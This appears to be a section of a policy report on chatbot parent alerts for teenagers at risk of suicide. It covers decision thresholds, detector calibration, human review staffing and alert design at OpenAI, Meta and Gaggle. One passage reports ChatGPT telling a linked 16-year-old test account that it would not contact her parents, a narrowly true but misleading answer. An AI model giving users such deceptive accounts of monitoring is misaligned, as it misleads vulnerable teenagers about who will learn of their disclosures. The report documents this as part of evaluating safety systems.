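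The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad each error is assumed to be. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his cancer risk were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same logic, a company that alerts parents only when a crisis is more likely than not is treating a missed crisis as no worse than a false alarm, and few parents would agree with that. A company could ask parents and teenagers how many false alerts they would accept to catch one more real crisis, though the two groups might give very different answers.

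C_FN is easy to overestimate because it should include only the harm that an alert would have prevented, and an alert doesn't always help. Suppose a crisis that nobody prevents is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, but an alert makes the difference in only one crisis out of ten. The ratio to use is then 1 to 20. If the parent is the source of the danger, alerting them may make things worse, and no probability of a crisis is high enough to justify it, so the company has to find somebody else to tell.

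The rule applies to each conversation separately, so a company can't just check that the average precision of its alerts is above 4.8%. Suppose that 1,335 of the 11,335 flags in the example each have a 90% chance of being a real crisis and the other 10,000 each have a 1.5% chance. The average is still 12%, but only the 1,335 flags justify an alert. The others might justify a crisis referral.

The same reasoning shows when human review is worthwhile. In the example, reviewers prevent about 8,990 false alarms and dismiss about 68 real crises, or one crisis for every 133 false alarms prevented. Review therefore reduces total harm unless a missed crisis is more than 133 times as bad as a false alarm. This comparison leaves out the reviewers' wages and the loss of privacy when a stranger reads a child's messages.

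### A different threshold for each response

It makes sense to offer Maya a hotline number on weak evidence, because she loses only a few seconds if she doesn't need it. The company should be much surer before it asks for a police visit, because an unnecessary one could frighten the whole family and, if it goes badly, put her in danger. The ratios below are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds could be.

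| Response | Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Act when the probability of a crisis exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | 1 to 500 | 0.2% |
| Human review | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Parent alert | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| Police visit | 1 to 2 | 33% |

In each row, the harm of a miss is what the child loses if the company doesn't take that step. If Maya's mother is already sitting with her, a police visit adds little, and the threshold for requesting one should be even higher. The lowest threshold, 0.2%, is just above the assumed base rate of 0.15%, so a company could almost justify showing every teenager a permanent link to a hotline. Interrupting every sad conversation with the hotline number is more intrusive and would need a higher threshold.

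*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) estimated such thresholds for adults in the United States. It compared follow-up contact, mostly phone calls, at $96 per patient with cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, at $1,088. The calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, and the therapy if at least 1.7% would. The therapy cost eleven times as much but needed only about twice the precision, because it prevented more attempts. The threshold therefore depends on how effective a response is as well as how much it costs. The study counted only money and patients' time as losses from a wrong flag, so its low thresholds don't apply to parent alerts, which can do other kinds of harm.

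### A score is not a probability

The 1 to 20 rule needs an actual probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Suppose a company trains a detector on equal numbers of crisis and harmless messages, and it gives a new message a score of 0.9. In a collection like the training data, that could mean odds of nine to one that the message shows a crisis. But if only 0.15% of what the detector scans in real use involves a crisis, there are about 666 harmless cases for each real one. The odds fall to 9 to 666, a probability of about 1.3%. That is too low for a parent alert under the rule, which would require a score of about 0.97. For the same reason, a score above 90%, like some in the complaint by Adam Raine's parents, doesn't by itself imply a 90% chance of a crisis.

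Elkan derived this correction assuming that only the base rate changes between training and use. Teenagers' conversations will differ from the training data in other ways, so the company also has to check its scores directly. It can sample several hundred conversations at each score level, have clinicians read them, and count how many involve a real crisis. If about 5% of the conversations assigned a 5% probability turn out to be crises, the detector is well calibrated at that level.

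Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models that predict self-harm or suicide and found that the developers had assessed calibration for only 15.

### What each mistake costs a family

A false alarm frightens a parent, who may leave work or wake her daughter at midnight to ask about a sentence from a short story. The daughter finds out that a stranger has read her chat. Her parents may take away her phone or read her other messages, where they could discover private things unrelated to suicide. They may pay for an unnecessary urgent appointment that another child needs. The daughter may decide never to confide in the chatbot again, which would make a later crisis harder to detect.

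If the system misses a crisis, a child can die or suffer a lasting injury. More often, she might get through weeks of it alone when her parents would have wanted to help. Parents who have linked their accounts may also mistake the absence of an alert for a sign that she is well.

False alarms can also cause missed crises. Parents who have twice rushed home over alerts triggered by song lyrics may not rush home for the third alert. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, call this "alarm fatigue" in clinicians. There seems to be no good evidence on how quickly parents develop it, but its effect could be large. Suppose parents act on 90% of alerts when most are right and 60% when most are wrong. Without review, the system in the example would alert the parents of 1,350 teenagers in crisis, and 810 of those teenagers would get help. With review,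 it would alert the parents of about 1,282, but about 1,154 would get help.

### Why OpenAI and Meta prefer false alarms

OpenAI and Meta have both said they would rather risk a false alarm than miss a real case. When OpenAI launched parent alerts, it accepted that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. Meta said it would "err on the side of caution" and tell the parent if a teenager's intent was ambiguous. It called this the right starting point and promised to keep monitoring the results.

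The best argument for this preference is that a death is irreversible, while most families can recover from an awkward conversation. A parent can also ask the child directly and find out things that a reviewer can't. Larry Magid, head of the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, had urged Meta to adopt the alerts. In Meta's announcement, he said that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if a child may be at risk of hurting themselves.

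The cost rule supports the companies' preference for caution when a case is ambiguous. If a reviewer has read Maya's conversation and still can't tell whether she means it, the probability of a crisis is probably far above 4.8%. Cases where a crisis is possible but unlikely are harder, and a general preference for caution doesn't determine how many of them should lead to an alert. Neither company's announcement gave a threshold or an error rate, so parents can't tell what the preference means in practice.

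A company that considers only its own interests may send more alerts than families would choose, because families sue over missed crises and newspapers report them, while needless alerts mostly cause private arguments at home. The extra alerts are harder to defend if many parents react badly or start to ignore them, and neither announcement offered evidence that the alerts help children.

The preference for false alarms over missed cases also depends heavily on human review. Meta said it would manually review every flagged chat while it kept improving its detection, which suggests that the reviews might eventually stop. In the worked example, removing the review would multiply false alarms by ten.

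A company's stated preference may not match how its system behaves. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers triggered no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, although OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

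### Detecting a disclosure and predicting an attempt

In the worked example, a crisis is something already present in the conversation, such as a teenager saying that she plans to kill herself. Clinicians can judge from her words whether the detector was right. Predicting whether she will attempt suicide in the next month is a different task, and both clinicians and software have a poor record at it.

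*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models had good overall accuracy, but most had a precision of 1% or less in predicting deaths by suicide. At least 99 out of 100 people a typical model flagged did not die by suicide in the period it covered.

Newer machine learning models have not solved the problem. Spittal and colleagues pooled results from 53 studies and found a precision of 6% for suicide and 16% to 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment. In studies that followed patients over time, the models classed as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Results for young people look similar. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* found a pooled sensitivity of 51% and specificity of 96% for self-injury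 without suicidal intent, so the models missed about half the cases.

The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), allows a comparison between these models and the chat detector in the example. A positive result multiplies the odds of a true case by this ratio. The detector's ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90, whereas the pooled ratios in Spittal and colleagues' review ranged from 6.5 to 9.9. With a ratio of 10, only about 1.5% of the flags among the million teenagers would be correct.

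The models in these reviews mostly used health records and similar data, such as diagnoses and past hospital visits. Software that reads chats might predict suicide attempts better, because a teenager's statement tonight that she has picked a day to kill herself is much more informative than a diagnosis from last year. But a company that claims to predict suicide from chats should have to prove it by following up what happened to the users, because a test of whether its software agrees with clinicians about what a message means can't show that it predicts suicide.

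Researchers disagree about how useful the existing models are. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and that hospitals should instead assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that critics put too much weight on precision, and that low precision may be acceptable if being flagged does no harm and the help has other benefits. In the later review, Seyedsalehi and colleagues identified five models that performed well on new data, but judged every study that developed a model to be at high risk of bias.

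Both arguments support having chatbots offer a crisis referral to any child who discloses suicidal thoughts, without first trying to predict what she will do. Seyedsalehi and Fazel's defence of low precision is much weaker for parent alerts, because a false alarm can harm the child.

The distinction between detection and prediction also affects how a company counts its mistakes. If Maya was suicidal on the night of the alert, the alert was correct even if she never made an attempt. A company that counted only later attempts as real crises would class most of its correct alerts as false positives. For the same reason, an alert to a parent should describe the kind of thing the child disclosed and should not estimate how likely she is to die.

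Requests for police visits are the hardest case because they can depend on both disclosure and prediction. If a teenager writes that she has already hurt herself, the reviewer is responding to a disclosure, but if she writes that she will do it tonight, the reviewer also has to guess whether she will act before anyone else can reach her. Applying the 33% threshold in the table requires estimating that probability, which is much harder than recognizing what she wrote.

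## Reviewing flagged conversations

In the example with one million teenagers, the software flags 11,335 conversations a week, and someone has to read each one before a parent hears anything. Families know very little about who these reviewers are. OpenAI and Meta have published only brief descriptions of how they review teenagers' flagged chats. Outsiders know more about Gaggle, the school monitoring company, partly because eight of its former reviewers talked to a journalist.

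### Who reads the conversations

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in August 2026 that the company's small team of trained reviewers is made up of full-time employees. She added that OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI hasn't said what training the reviewers receive, whether any are clinicians or how many work at night.

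OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest description of what the company's reviewers see, though it is mainly about users who threaten violence. In those cases, reviewers read the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They work on secure systems with limited access to the user's information. The most serious cases get a longer investigation with structured criteria, and mental health experts help with difficult ones. Reviews of teenagers' self-harm conversations may work the same way, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

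Meta doesn't say whether its reviewers are employees or contractors, which matters because it outsources other moderation work. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reported that outsourced Meta moderators in Ghana earned a base wage of £65 a month, though Meta said it requires its contractors to pay fairly.

Gaggle has two layers of reviewers. The first reviewer decides whether a flagged item is harmless. Anything that might be harmful goes to a second reviewer, who studies the context and judges how urgent it is, according to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*. Gaggle then emails the school, or phones if the danger seems immediate, and school officials take over.

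In *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives*, Keierleber (2022) found that as many as 600 contractors did the first reading, hundreds of them for $10 an hour. Only about two dozen reviewers were employees. None of the contractors Keierleber interviewed had worked in school safety or mental health before. They said they were hired without an interview and that their training was a slideshow and an online quiz. Reviewers were under pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. One of them read students' messages on her laptop while watching her child play basketball.

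Gaggle responded that contractors make only the first pass and hand on anything doubtful. But a crisis that the first reader dismisses never reaches the second. The company may have raised its hiring standards since then. It still advertises for temporary contractors, but its undated job advertisement, *Content Moderator (Contract)*, lists experience in fields such as education and crisis management under its requirements.

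| | OpenAI | Meta | Gaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads | Full-time employees | Not disclosed | Contractors, then employees |
| Qualifications | "Specially trained"; no details | Not disclosed | Team includes social workers and therapists, but numbers not disclosed |
| Hours of cover | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Round the clock |
| Text seen | Whole context in violence cases; not disclosed for self-harm | Not disclosed | Text around the flagged passage |
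| Speed | Aims to alert parents within an hour | Not disclosed | About 15 minutes for the most serious cases |
| How long it keeps flagged text | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 30 days if harmless; otherwise until the pupil leaves, the contract ends or the district asks for deletion |
| Appeal against a mistaken alert | Questions to customer support; no appeal route disclosed | Not disclosed | Says it supports parents in correcting errors |
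| Independent audit of reviewers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Gaggle's column is the fullest, but most of its entries are the company's own claims. *Beyond the Classroom*, an article on a Northwestern University law journal's website, calls Gaggle's data on lives saved self-reported and unverifiable. Gaggle also says it anonymises student information, but former contractors told Keierleber they had sometimes come across names.

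OpenAI's customers have little recourse if a reviewer misjudges a conversation. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI has published no way for a teenager who says a flagged message was a song lyric to request a second review. Parents who doubt an alert can contact customer support, but OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that support staff can't give them the transcript.

### A workable procedure

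Reviewers should read flags in order of urgency. A message from a child who says she has just hurt herself, or will tonight, should come before one from a child who has a plan but no date. Expressions of vague hopelessness can wait longer. The order has to change as new messages arrive, so that a child's conversation moves up if she says she has picked a day. Detectors often confuse adjacent risk levels, so even the least urgent flags need a review deadline, such as the end of the same evening.

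Reviewers need to see the messages around the flagged one, the chatbot's replies and any earlier flags on the account to tell whether a child is quoting a song lyric or saying goodbye. They also need to know the child's age, whether a parent has linked an account and whether the child has said anything that suggests home is dangerous. They rarely need months of unrelated chats, so the software can show them the current conversation first and log each time they open anything older.

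Gaggle gives its reviewers a translation tool for languages they don't know, but translation can lose slang and jokes. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that teenagers in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore talk about distress differently, and that OpenAI probably needs reviewers in many countries. A team spread across time zones would also have someone working in the daytime when a child writes at midnight.

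Written criteria should reduce the decision to a few questions. Is the child writing about herself? Is it happening now? Has she mentioned a plan, a time or access to means? Is there any reason not to tell her parent? The criteria also need a rule for unclear cases, such as Meta's, which is to alert the parent when intent is ambiguous. Otherwise reviewers will settle doubts differently or guess what their manager wants. Molly McElligott, a former Gaggle employee, told Keierleber that reviewers were in effect judged against managers' opinions of what was concerning. When she raised a possibly inappropriate relationship between a child and an adult, she was told she was being overdramatic.

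A second reviewer can reduce either missed crises or false alarms, depending on how the company combines the two judgments. Suppose each reviewer would escalate 95% of real crises and 10% of false flags, and their mistakes are independent. If both must agree, the company escalates 90% of the crises and 1% of the false flags. If either can escalate alone, it escalates 99.75% of the crises and 19% of the false flags. It makes sense to let either reviewer escalate when a child may be in immediate danger and to require agreement when the case is less urgent. An on-call clinician could decide the hardest cases.

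Reviewers should write down what they saw, which criterion it met and what they decided. Two sentences are enough. Without a record of reasons, nobody can answer a complaint or work out why two similar conversations led to different outcomes. The company should delete the conversation on a fixed date, but it can usually keep the record longer.

The alert should include a simple way for the parent or the teenager to report a mistake. The teenager needs this option because the parent hasn't seen the chat. Someone other than the original reviewer should then reread the conversation. If the alert was wrong, the company should tell the parent and remove the flag from any running risk score, so that a misread horror story, for example, doesn't count against the child later.

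Nobody complains when a reviewer dismisses a real crisis, so the company has to look for these mistakes itself. In the worked example, reviewers dismiss about 9,050 flags a week, and 68 of them, or 0.75%, are real crises. If clinicians reread a random 300 of the dismissed flags, they would find about two real crises on average, and would have about a 10% chance of finding none. An audit therefore needs a few thousand conversations to estimate the rate of missed crises reliably. Clinicians have to do the audit before the company deletes the conversations, and it exposes more children's chats to another reader.

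### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a careful reading takes six minutes, including notes, and a reviewer can read for six hours of an eight-hour shift.

Flags per day: 11,335 ÷ 7 ≈ 1,620

Reading time: 1,620 × 6 minutes = 162 hours

Shifts per day: 162 ÷ 6 = 27

Reviewers on a five-day week: 27 × 7 ÷ 5 ≈ 38

If 15% of the staff are on holiday, ill or training at any time, the company needs about 45 reviewers. At 300 items an hour, the pace Gaggle's reviewers described, one person could do the whole day's work in under five and a half hours. The time allowed for each case therefore affects the budget far more than any other number here, and neither OpenAI nor Meta has published it.

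With twenty-seven shifts a day, nine people are on duty at any moment, and together they can read about 68 conversations an hour. That matches the average number of flags but not the evening peak. If 120 flags an hour arrive between 8 p.m. and midnight and 57 an hour during the rest of the day, 210 conversations are waiting by midnight, and a child whose message is flagged at midnight waits just over three hours for a review. The queue doesn't clear until the next evening. If the company stopped reviewing between midnight and 8 a.m., 666 conversations would be waiting when reviewers returned, some from children who had written that they would act that night.

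To keep the wait below an hour, the queue must never hold more than an hour's work. If the evening team can read *c* conversations an hour, the queue at midnight is 4 × (120 − *c*), which must be no larger than *c*. The team must therefore read at least 96 an hour. That takes 13 reviewers instead of nine, and they have to stay until the queue shrinks. A real team would also need some spare capacity, because flags arrive in bursts.

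A company that can't afford the extra reviewers could raise the detector's threshold. Nine reviewers can keep the wait under an hour if no more than about 84 flags an hour arrive in the evening, so flags would have to fall by 30%. If the higher threshold also lowered the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 84%, it would miss 90 more teenagers in crisis every week. The company's figures on speed would still look better, because they leave out conversations that were never flagged.

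The nine reviewers could instead meet the target by cutting their reading time from six minutes to 4.2, and no parent would notice. Josh Golin of Fairplay had good reason to ask, as Engadget reported, how many chats OpenAI reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each.

Triage is usually the better solution. If a quarter of the flags are urgent, only 30 urgent flags an hour arrive during the evening peak, and nine reviewers can start on them almost at once. The others wait up to about four hours. The one-hour target then covers the children who need it most, and the company can keep its threshold unchanged. Triage still depends on the software putting the right conversations in the urgent queue.

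When the hour starts also matters. Jonas promised an alert within an hour of the prompt, whereas OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the adult version a goal of reviewing notifications in under an hour. If the hour is counted from the flag and the detector waits for the conversation to end, an hour could pass before the review begins.

OpenAI's alerts seem to have become faster. In Common Sense Media's November 2025 tests, they took from 24 hours to more than 48, and some that the testers expected never came. *ChatGPT for Teens*, which Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published in October 2026, describes two alerts from just before the August launch. One came three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after. Two alerts after the launch arrived within an hour. Four alerts are too few to establish how often OpenAI meets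 its target, which it was calling a commitment by October, according to Tech Times UK. When no alert came, the testers couldn't tell whether the software had missed the conversation or a reviewer had dismissed it.

### How reliable the reviewers are

The worked example assumes that reviewers recognize 95% of real crises, which is a guess. Even the specialist counsellors who graded the krisenchat transcripts often disagreed about who was at high risk, and less experienced reviewers under time pressure would probably do worse. But deciding whether to alert a parent is easier than choosing between four grades of risk, and much of the disagreement may be between higher grades that would all lead to an alert.

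People who check a computer's output tend to go along with it, a habit called automation bias. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 next to Maya's message may look for reasons to confirm the flag, and one who sees 0.55 may look for reasons to dismiss it. If reviewers simply follow the score, the company pays for a second check that adds nothing to the first.

When seven out of eight flags are false, reviewers could just as plausibly develop the opposite habit of dismissing them. Conor Scott, a former Gaggle contractor, told Keierleber that 99% of what the software flagged was ordinary material such as sunsets and history essays. Another said he welcomed harmless items because they raised his hourly count and left him more time for the serious ones.

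No published study seems to have examined either habit among people who review children's chats. A company can protect against both fairly cheaply by hiding the score until the reviewer has made a first judgement, and by mixing invented conversations with known answers into the queue. The invented conversations show how often reviewers miss a crisis, and using them doesn't expose another real child's words.

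The work is also hard on reviewers. In the example, each reviewer reads 60 conversations a shift, and about seven of them come from a teenager in crisis. Over a working year that is roughly 1,600 suicidal teenagers, and the reviewer may never learn what happened to any of them. A former Gaggle contractor said he quit because explicit material had left him unable to sleep. Gaggle's employees could attend group therapy twice a month, but its contractors had no mental health benefits. A freelance moderator for the dating app Bumble, who reviewed 600 abuse reports in five hours, also did not get the support that staff received, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023).

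Strain and haste make each other worse. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that almost all moderators are paid partly according to performance targets, with bonuses of up to a quarter of total salary. A crisis reviewer on such a contract would lose money by rereading an ambiguous conversation. Companies should pay these reviewers for their time, limit how long they read each day and tell them the outcome when a family is willing to share it. McElligott said hearing back from schools was very rewarding, and feedback would also help reviewers learn from their mistakes.

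### Human review or automatic alerts

Children lose privacy when a stranger reads their chats, and most of the children affected aren't suicidal. But in the example, reviewers stop nine out of ten harmless flags from becoming false alerts. Without review, those teenagers' parents would get a frightening message about the chat. Many of the teenagers would probably rather have a stranger read it, provided that the stranger is well trained, bound to confidentiality and not working in a public place.

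That argument works only if an alert would otherwise go out. If a teenager's account isn't linked to a parent's, reading her conversation can't prevent a false parent alert, so the company needs another reason to read it, such as deciding whether to contact emergency services. OpenAI didn't tell Engadget what it does, if anything, when it flags an unlinked account over eating disorders.

Gaggle has published the most favourable evidence for human review. It says its reviewers sent alerts for less than 3% of what its software flagged, 40 times fewer alerts than the software alone would have sent. But that figure doesn't show whether the reviewers were right to dismiss the rest. The software also relied largely on keywords, at least in 2022, and flagged essays about *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A good language model would make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving human reviewers less to correct.

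Some of the alerts that reviewers forward are also debatable. Teeth Logsdon-Wallace, a 14-year-old in Minneapolis, wrote a class assignment about a past suicide attempt and how music had helped him cope. Gaggle flagged it to a school counsellor, which he considered a violation of his privacy. Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* advertises less than 1% false positives, but whether his case would count as a false positive depends on how the company defines the term.

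Automatic alerts have the advantage of going out immediately, at any hour, without anyone at the company reading the chat. The best language models have also done better than clinicians at picking suicidal statements out of long conversations, so companies can no longer safely assume that a human reader is more accurate. At least some specialized products already respond quickly. Common Sense Media found that mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure.

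The case for alerting parents without review is strongest when a flag is almost certainly right. In the earlier example, 1,335 flags a week each had a 90% chance of being a real crisis. Alerting every parent automatically would cause about 134 false alarms a week. Reviewers would prevent 120 of those but, at the assumed error rate, would also dismiss 60 real crises. If a missed crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, review does more harm than good, even before counting the delay. Reviewers would surely dismiss a smaller share of obvious crises than of crises overall, but they would have to miss less than about 0.5% of the obvious ones for review to be worthwhile.

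Alerting a parent can endanger a child whose home is unsafe. One of the teenagers Common Sense Media invented was suicidal and lived with an abusive father, who she said would kill her if anyone contacted him. Her messages about suicide were explicit, so a system that automatically alerted parents could have told him. Software can also look for signs of abuse, but it would have to find them every time, because an alert can't be taken back.

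A company could reasonably send automatic alerts when the risk of suicide is nearly certain and a separate check finds no sign of danger at home, and have a reviewer read the conversation immediately afterwards. Everything less certain should go to a reviewer first. Meta, or any other company, should publish how often its reviewers overrule the software at each score level, and how often the reviewers turn out to be right, before it stops reviewing flags.

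## Alerting parents

Once a reviewer confirms a flag, the company can alert a parent only if it has an adult's contact details and knows that the user is a minor. Whether it has this information usually depends on choices the family made when the teenager signed up.

### Which accounts count as a child's

The easiest way to identify children is to ask their age, but a child who wants the adult version can lie. OpenAI therefore also uses age prediction, in which software estimates whether a user is under 18. The signals it uses include how long the account has existed, when the person uses it and what they talk about, according to Common Sense Media. An adult misclassified as a teenager can verify their age through an outside identity service.

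Mistaking a child for an adult is more serious than mistaking an adult for a teenager, because the child loses the protections for teenagers, including parent alerts, while the adult gets more cautious answers until she proves her age. When it launched parental controls, OpenAI promised to apply the teen settings whenever it was unsure of someone's age.

Common Sense Media's tests suggest the software is less cautious than that. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

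Fowler (2026) argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that OpenAI should recognize teenagers much faster or check ages before giving anyone access. A handful of test accounts can't establish an error rate, and software that studies habits may need more than a week to recognize a teenager. Still, a user's statement that she is 13 is better evidence of her age than any pattern of login times. She could be writing fiction, so OpenAI shouldn't treat the statement as proof, but it could turn on the teen settings and ask her to verify her age.

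Some teenagers use ChatGPT without logging in, so they have no account to link to a parent. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, list this among the things OpenAI hasn't explained, along with how well it detects false ages.

### Linking a parent

To link their ChatGPT accounts, either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation to the other's email address or phone number, and the other must accept it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent. Once linked, the parent can change some of the teenager's settings but can't read their conversations.

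Alerts are on by default, but OpenAI warns that they may not start until a few hours after a parent links the accounts. A parent who is worried about that same night could easily assume that alerts work immediately, so the confirmation screen should show when they will start.

OpenAI's instructions don't describe any check that the adult is a parent. A teenager could link to an older friend or to a second account of her own, and her parents wouldn't know that she had used up her one link. A controlling boyfriend could press her to link to him, and he would then get the alert when she was in crisis. Asking the adult for identification would prevent some of this, but it would put off honest parents, and too few may be signing up already. Torney and Radesky write that parental controls, particularly on social media, don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

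Limiting alerts to one parent is harder to defend. If Maya's account is linked to her mother, who is on a night shift, her father gets no alert even though he is asleep in the next room. Suppose each parent independently has a 70% chance of seeing an alert within an hour. At least one of them would then see it 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). The gain would be smaller at night, when both may be asleep, but adding a second contact would still be an easy improvement. It should be an adult Maya agrees to, because each extra contact learns something private about her.

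Meta built its alerts on Instagram's existing supervision tools, so parents who supervised a teenager there didn't need to set up another link. By October 2026, its alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to Scripps News' *Meta now alerts parents when teens search for self-harm content* (2026). Neither company seems to have published how many teenagers have a linked account.

### What triggers an alert

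OpenAI's first alerts covered only self-harm. In July 2026 it added alerts about teenagers whose accounts it had deactivated over violent threats or acts of violence. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) explains that the company developed these alerts with advice from Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent violence. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders in August.

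The standard for alerting a parent differs by topic. Reviewers have to find a "serious" self-harm concern, but for eating disorders they need only find behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern. That seems like a lower standard, which may be sensible because people can hide an eating disorder for a long time while it damages their health. If a boy writes about revenge, OpenAI alerts his parents only if he breaks its rules and loses access, and by then he may have moved to another chatbot.

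Alert coverage also varies by product. The eating disorder alerts cover ordinary chats but not Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) or ChatGPT Work, which can browse websites and run code. A teenager who asked ChatGPT Work to plan dangerously small meals wouldn't trigger an alert.

Meta's alerts cover suicide and self-harm. Neither company lists psychosis. One of Common Sense Media's testers posed as a teenager who heard voices and hadn't slept for four days, and a real teenager in that state may need a doctor as urgently as a suicidal one. But every extra topic adds work and false alarms. If a separate psychosis detector had the same 99% specificity as the detector in the example with a million teenagers, it would send reviewers roughly another 10,000 false flags a week.

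Parents aren't always alerted when ChatGPT gives their child a hotline number, even if the child has expressed an intent to self-harm. OpenAI acknowledged this on a resource page described in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*. Because parents may assume they will hear about every such conversation, OpenAI should explain this when they link their accounts.

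### A bare warning or the child's own words

OpenAI's alerts contain very little information. One that Common Sense Media received in August 2026 began "We recently detected a prompt from your child" and mentioned suicide or self-harm, but didn't give the time of the conversation. OpenAI didn't repeat the alert, although the testers kept discussing suicide and self-harm from the same account.

An alert that doesn't say when the child wrote the message has a serious flaw. A parent who reads "recently" at breakfast can't tell whether her daughter wrote it an hour ago or two days ago, and she may need to decide whether to pull her out of school. A second alert should follow if the risk worsens. A parent who hears on Monday that her daughter mentioned a vague wish to die, but hears nothing on Tuesday when her daughter picks a day to kill herself, may conclude that the danger has passed.

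It is harder to decide whether an alert should include what the child wrote. The main argument for leaving the messages out is privacy. Maya's messages might mention her sexuality or an argument with her mother, and a parent who reads them could focus on that and forget about the suicide risk. A frightening sentence can also look worse out of context. OpenAI has said from the start that it will share only what a parent or responder needs to protect the teenager.

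The argument for including more in an alert is that a parent can't judge a bare warning. If Maya says she was quoting a song, her mother has no way to check. When OpenAI added the alerts about violence, it published a comment from Vidhya Ramalingam, Moonshot's founder, praising alerts that come "with a route to more context". That route is limited, since OpenAI's support staff won't provide the transcript.

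The earlier 1 to 20 weighting gave an alert threshold of 4.8%. Suppose that quoting the child doubles the harm of a false alarm and makes a correct alert 20% more useful. The weights become 2 and 24, and the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 26, or 7.7%. Cases between the two thresholds would then justify a warning without a quotation, but not one with it.

The reviewer could summarize only the facts that affect what the parent should do. Maya's mother might read: "At 9.40 this evening Maya wrote about ending her life and mentioned a day. A trained reviewer has read the conversation. Please make sure someone is with her now." She would know how urgent the situation is without seeing anything else Maya wrote. If the reviewer isn't sure that Maya was writing about herself, the reviewer should say so in the alert. If a child appears to have hurt herself already, the parent also needs any details a doctor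 would ask for.

OpenAI tells people who agree to receive alerts about an adult friend or relative that the messages are meant to encourage a check-in. This would also be a good way to introduce most alerts to parents, since a parent who expects to check on her child is less likely to begin with an accusation.

### Getting the message to a parent in time

In September 2025, OpenAI expected alerts to reach parents within hours of a flag. Its later one-hour target is a large improvement, but OpenAI can meet it even if a parent doesn't open the alert until the next morning.

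OpenAI alerts parents by email, text message and push notification, depending on the parent's contact details and settings. Parents can miss any of these at night, when many people silence their phones, and an email about suicide can sit unread. The mental health apps that Common Sense Media tested phoned the parent instead. A call is more likely to wake someone, and the caller finds out whether anyone answered.

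Phoning every parent would be expensive for a product as large as ChatGPT, but most alerts wouldn't need a call. The alert could include a button for parents to confirm they have read it. If nobody presses it within 15 minutes and the case is urgent, a member of staff could phone the parent, then try a second contact. The company would also know when it had failed to reach a parent and might need to consider the emergency services. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has described a step like this.

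### Telling the teenager, and switching alerts off

Neither OpenAI's help page nor Meta's announcement explains whether teenagers are told when an alert goes to their parents. Teenagers will probably learn about the alert when a parent raises it with them.

She may even have been misled. In September 2026, a Common Sense Media tester used an account registered to a 16-year-old and linked to a parent, and ChatGPT wrote that it wouldn't contact her parents. This was narrowly true, because OpenAI's staff send the alerts, but a teenager would take it to mean that her parents wouldn't be told. OpenAI could give the model accurate information about the account's alerts and train it to answer questions about them honestly.

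It is usually best to tell the teenager when the alert goes out, in a short message that explains what her parent has been told. An earlier warning would let her tell her parent herself, which would be better for both of them, but a teenager who plans to act that night might leave the house or act sooner. The reviewer should be able to delay the message to the teenager when there is such a risk.

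Parents can change how they receive OpenAI's alerts, and either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, the alerts stop immediately and OpenAI notifies the parent. This is a reasonable compromise, because a teenager who couldn't unlink could open another account with a false age without her parents knowing. But the notice doesn't include her reason for unlinking, so a parent may see it as a small act of independence even if her daughter first wrote about suicide an hour earlier. OpenAI could finish reviewing any flags from before the unlinking and still alert the parent about them, unless there is reason to think that home is unsafe.

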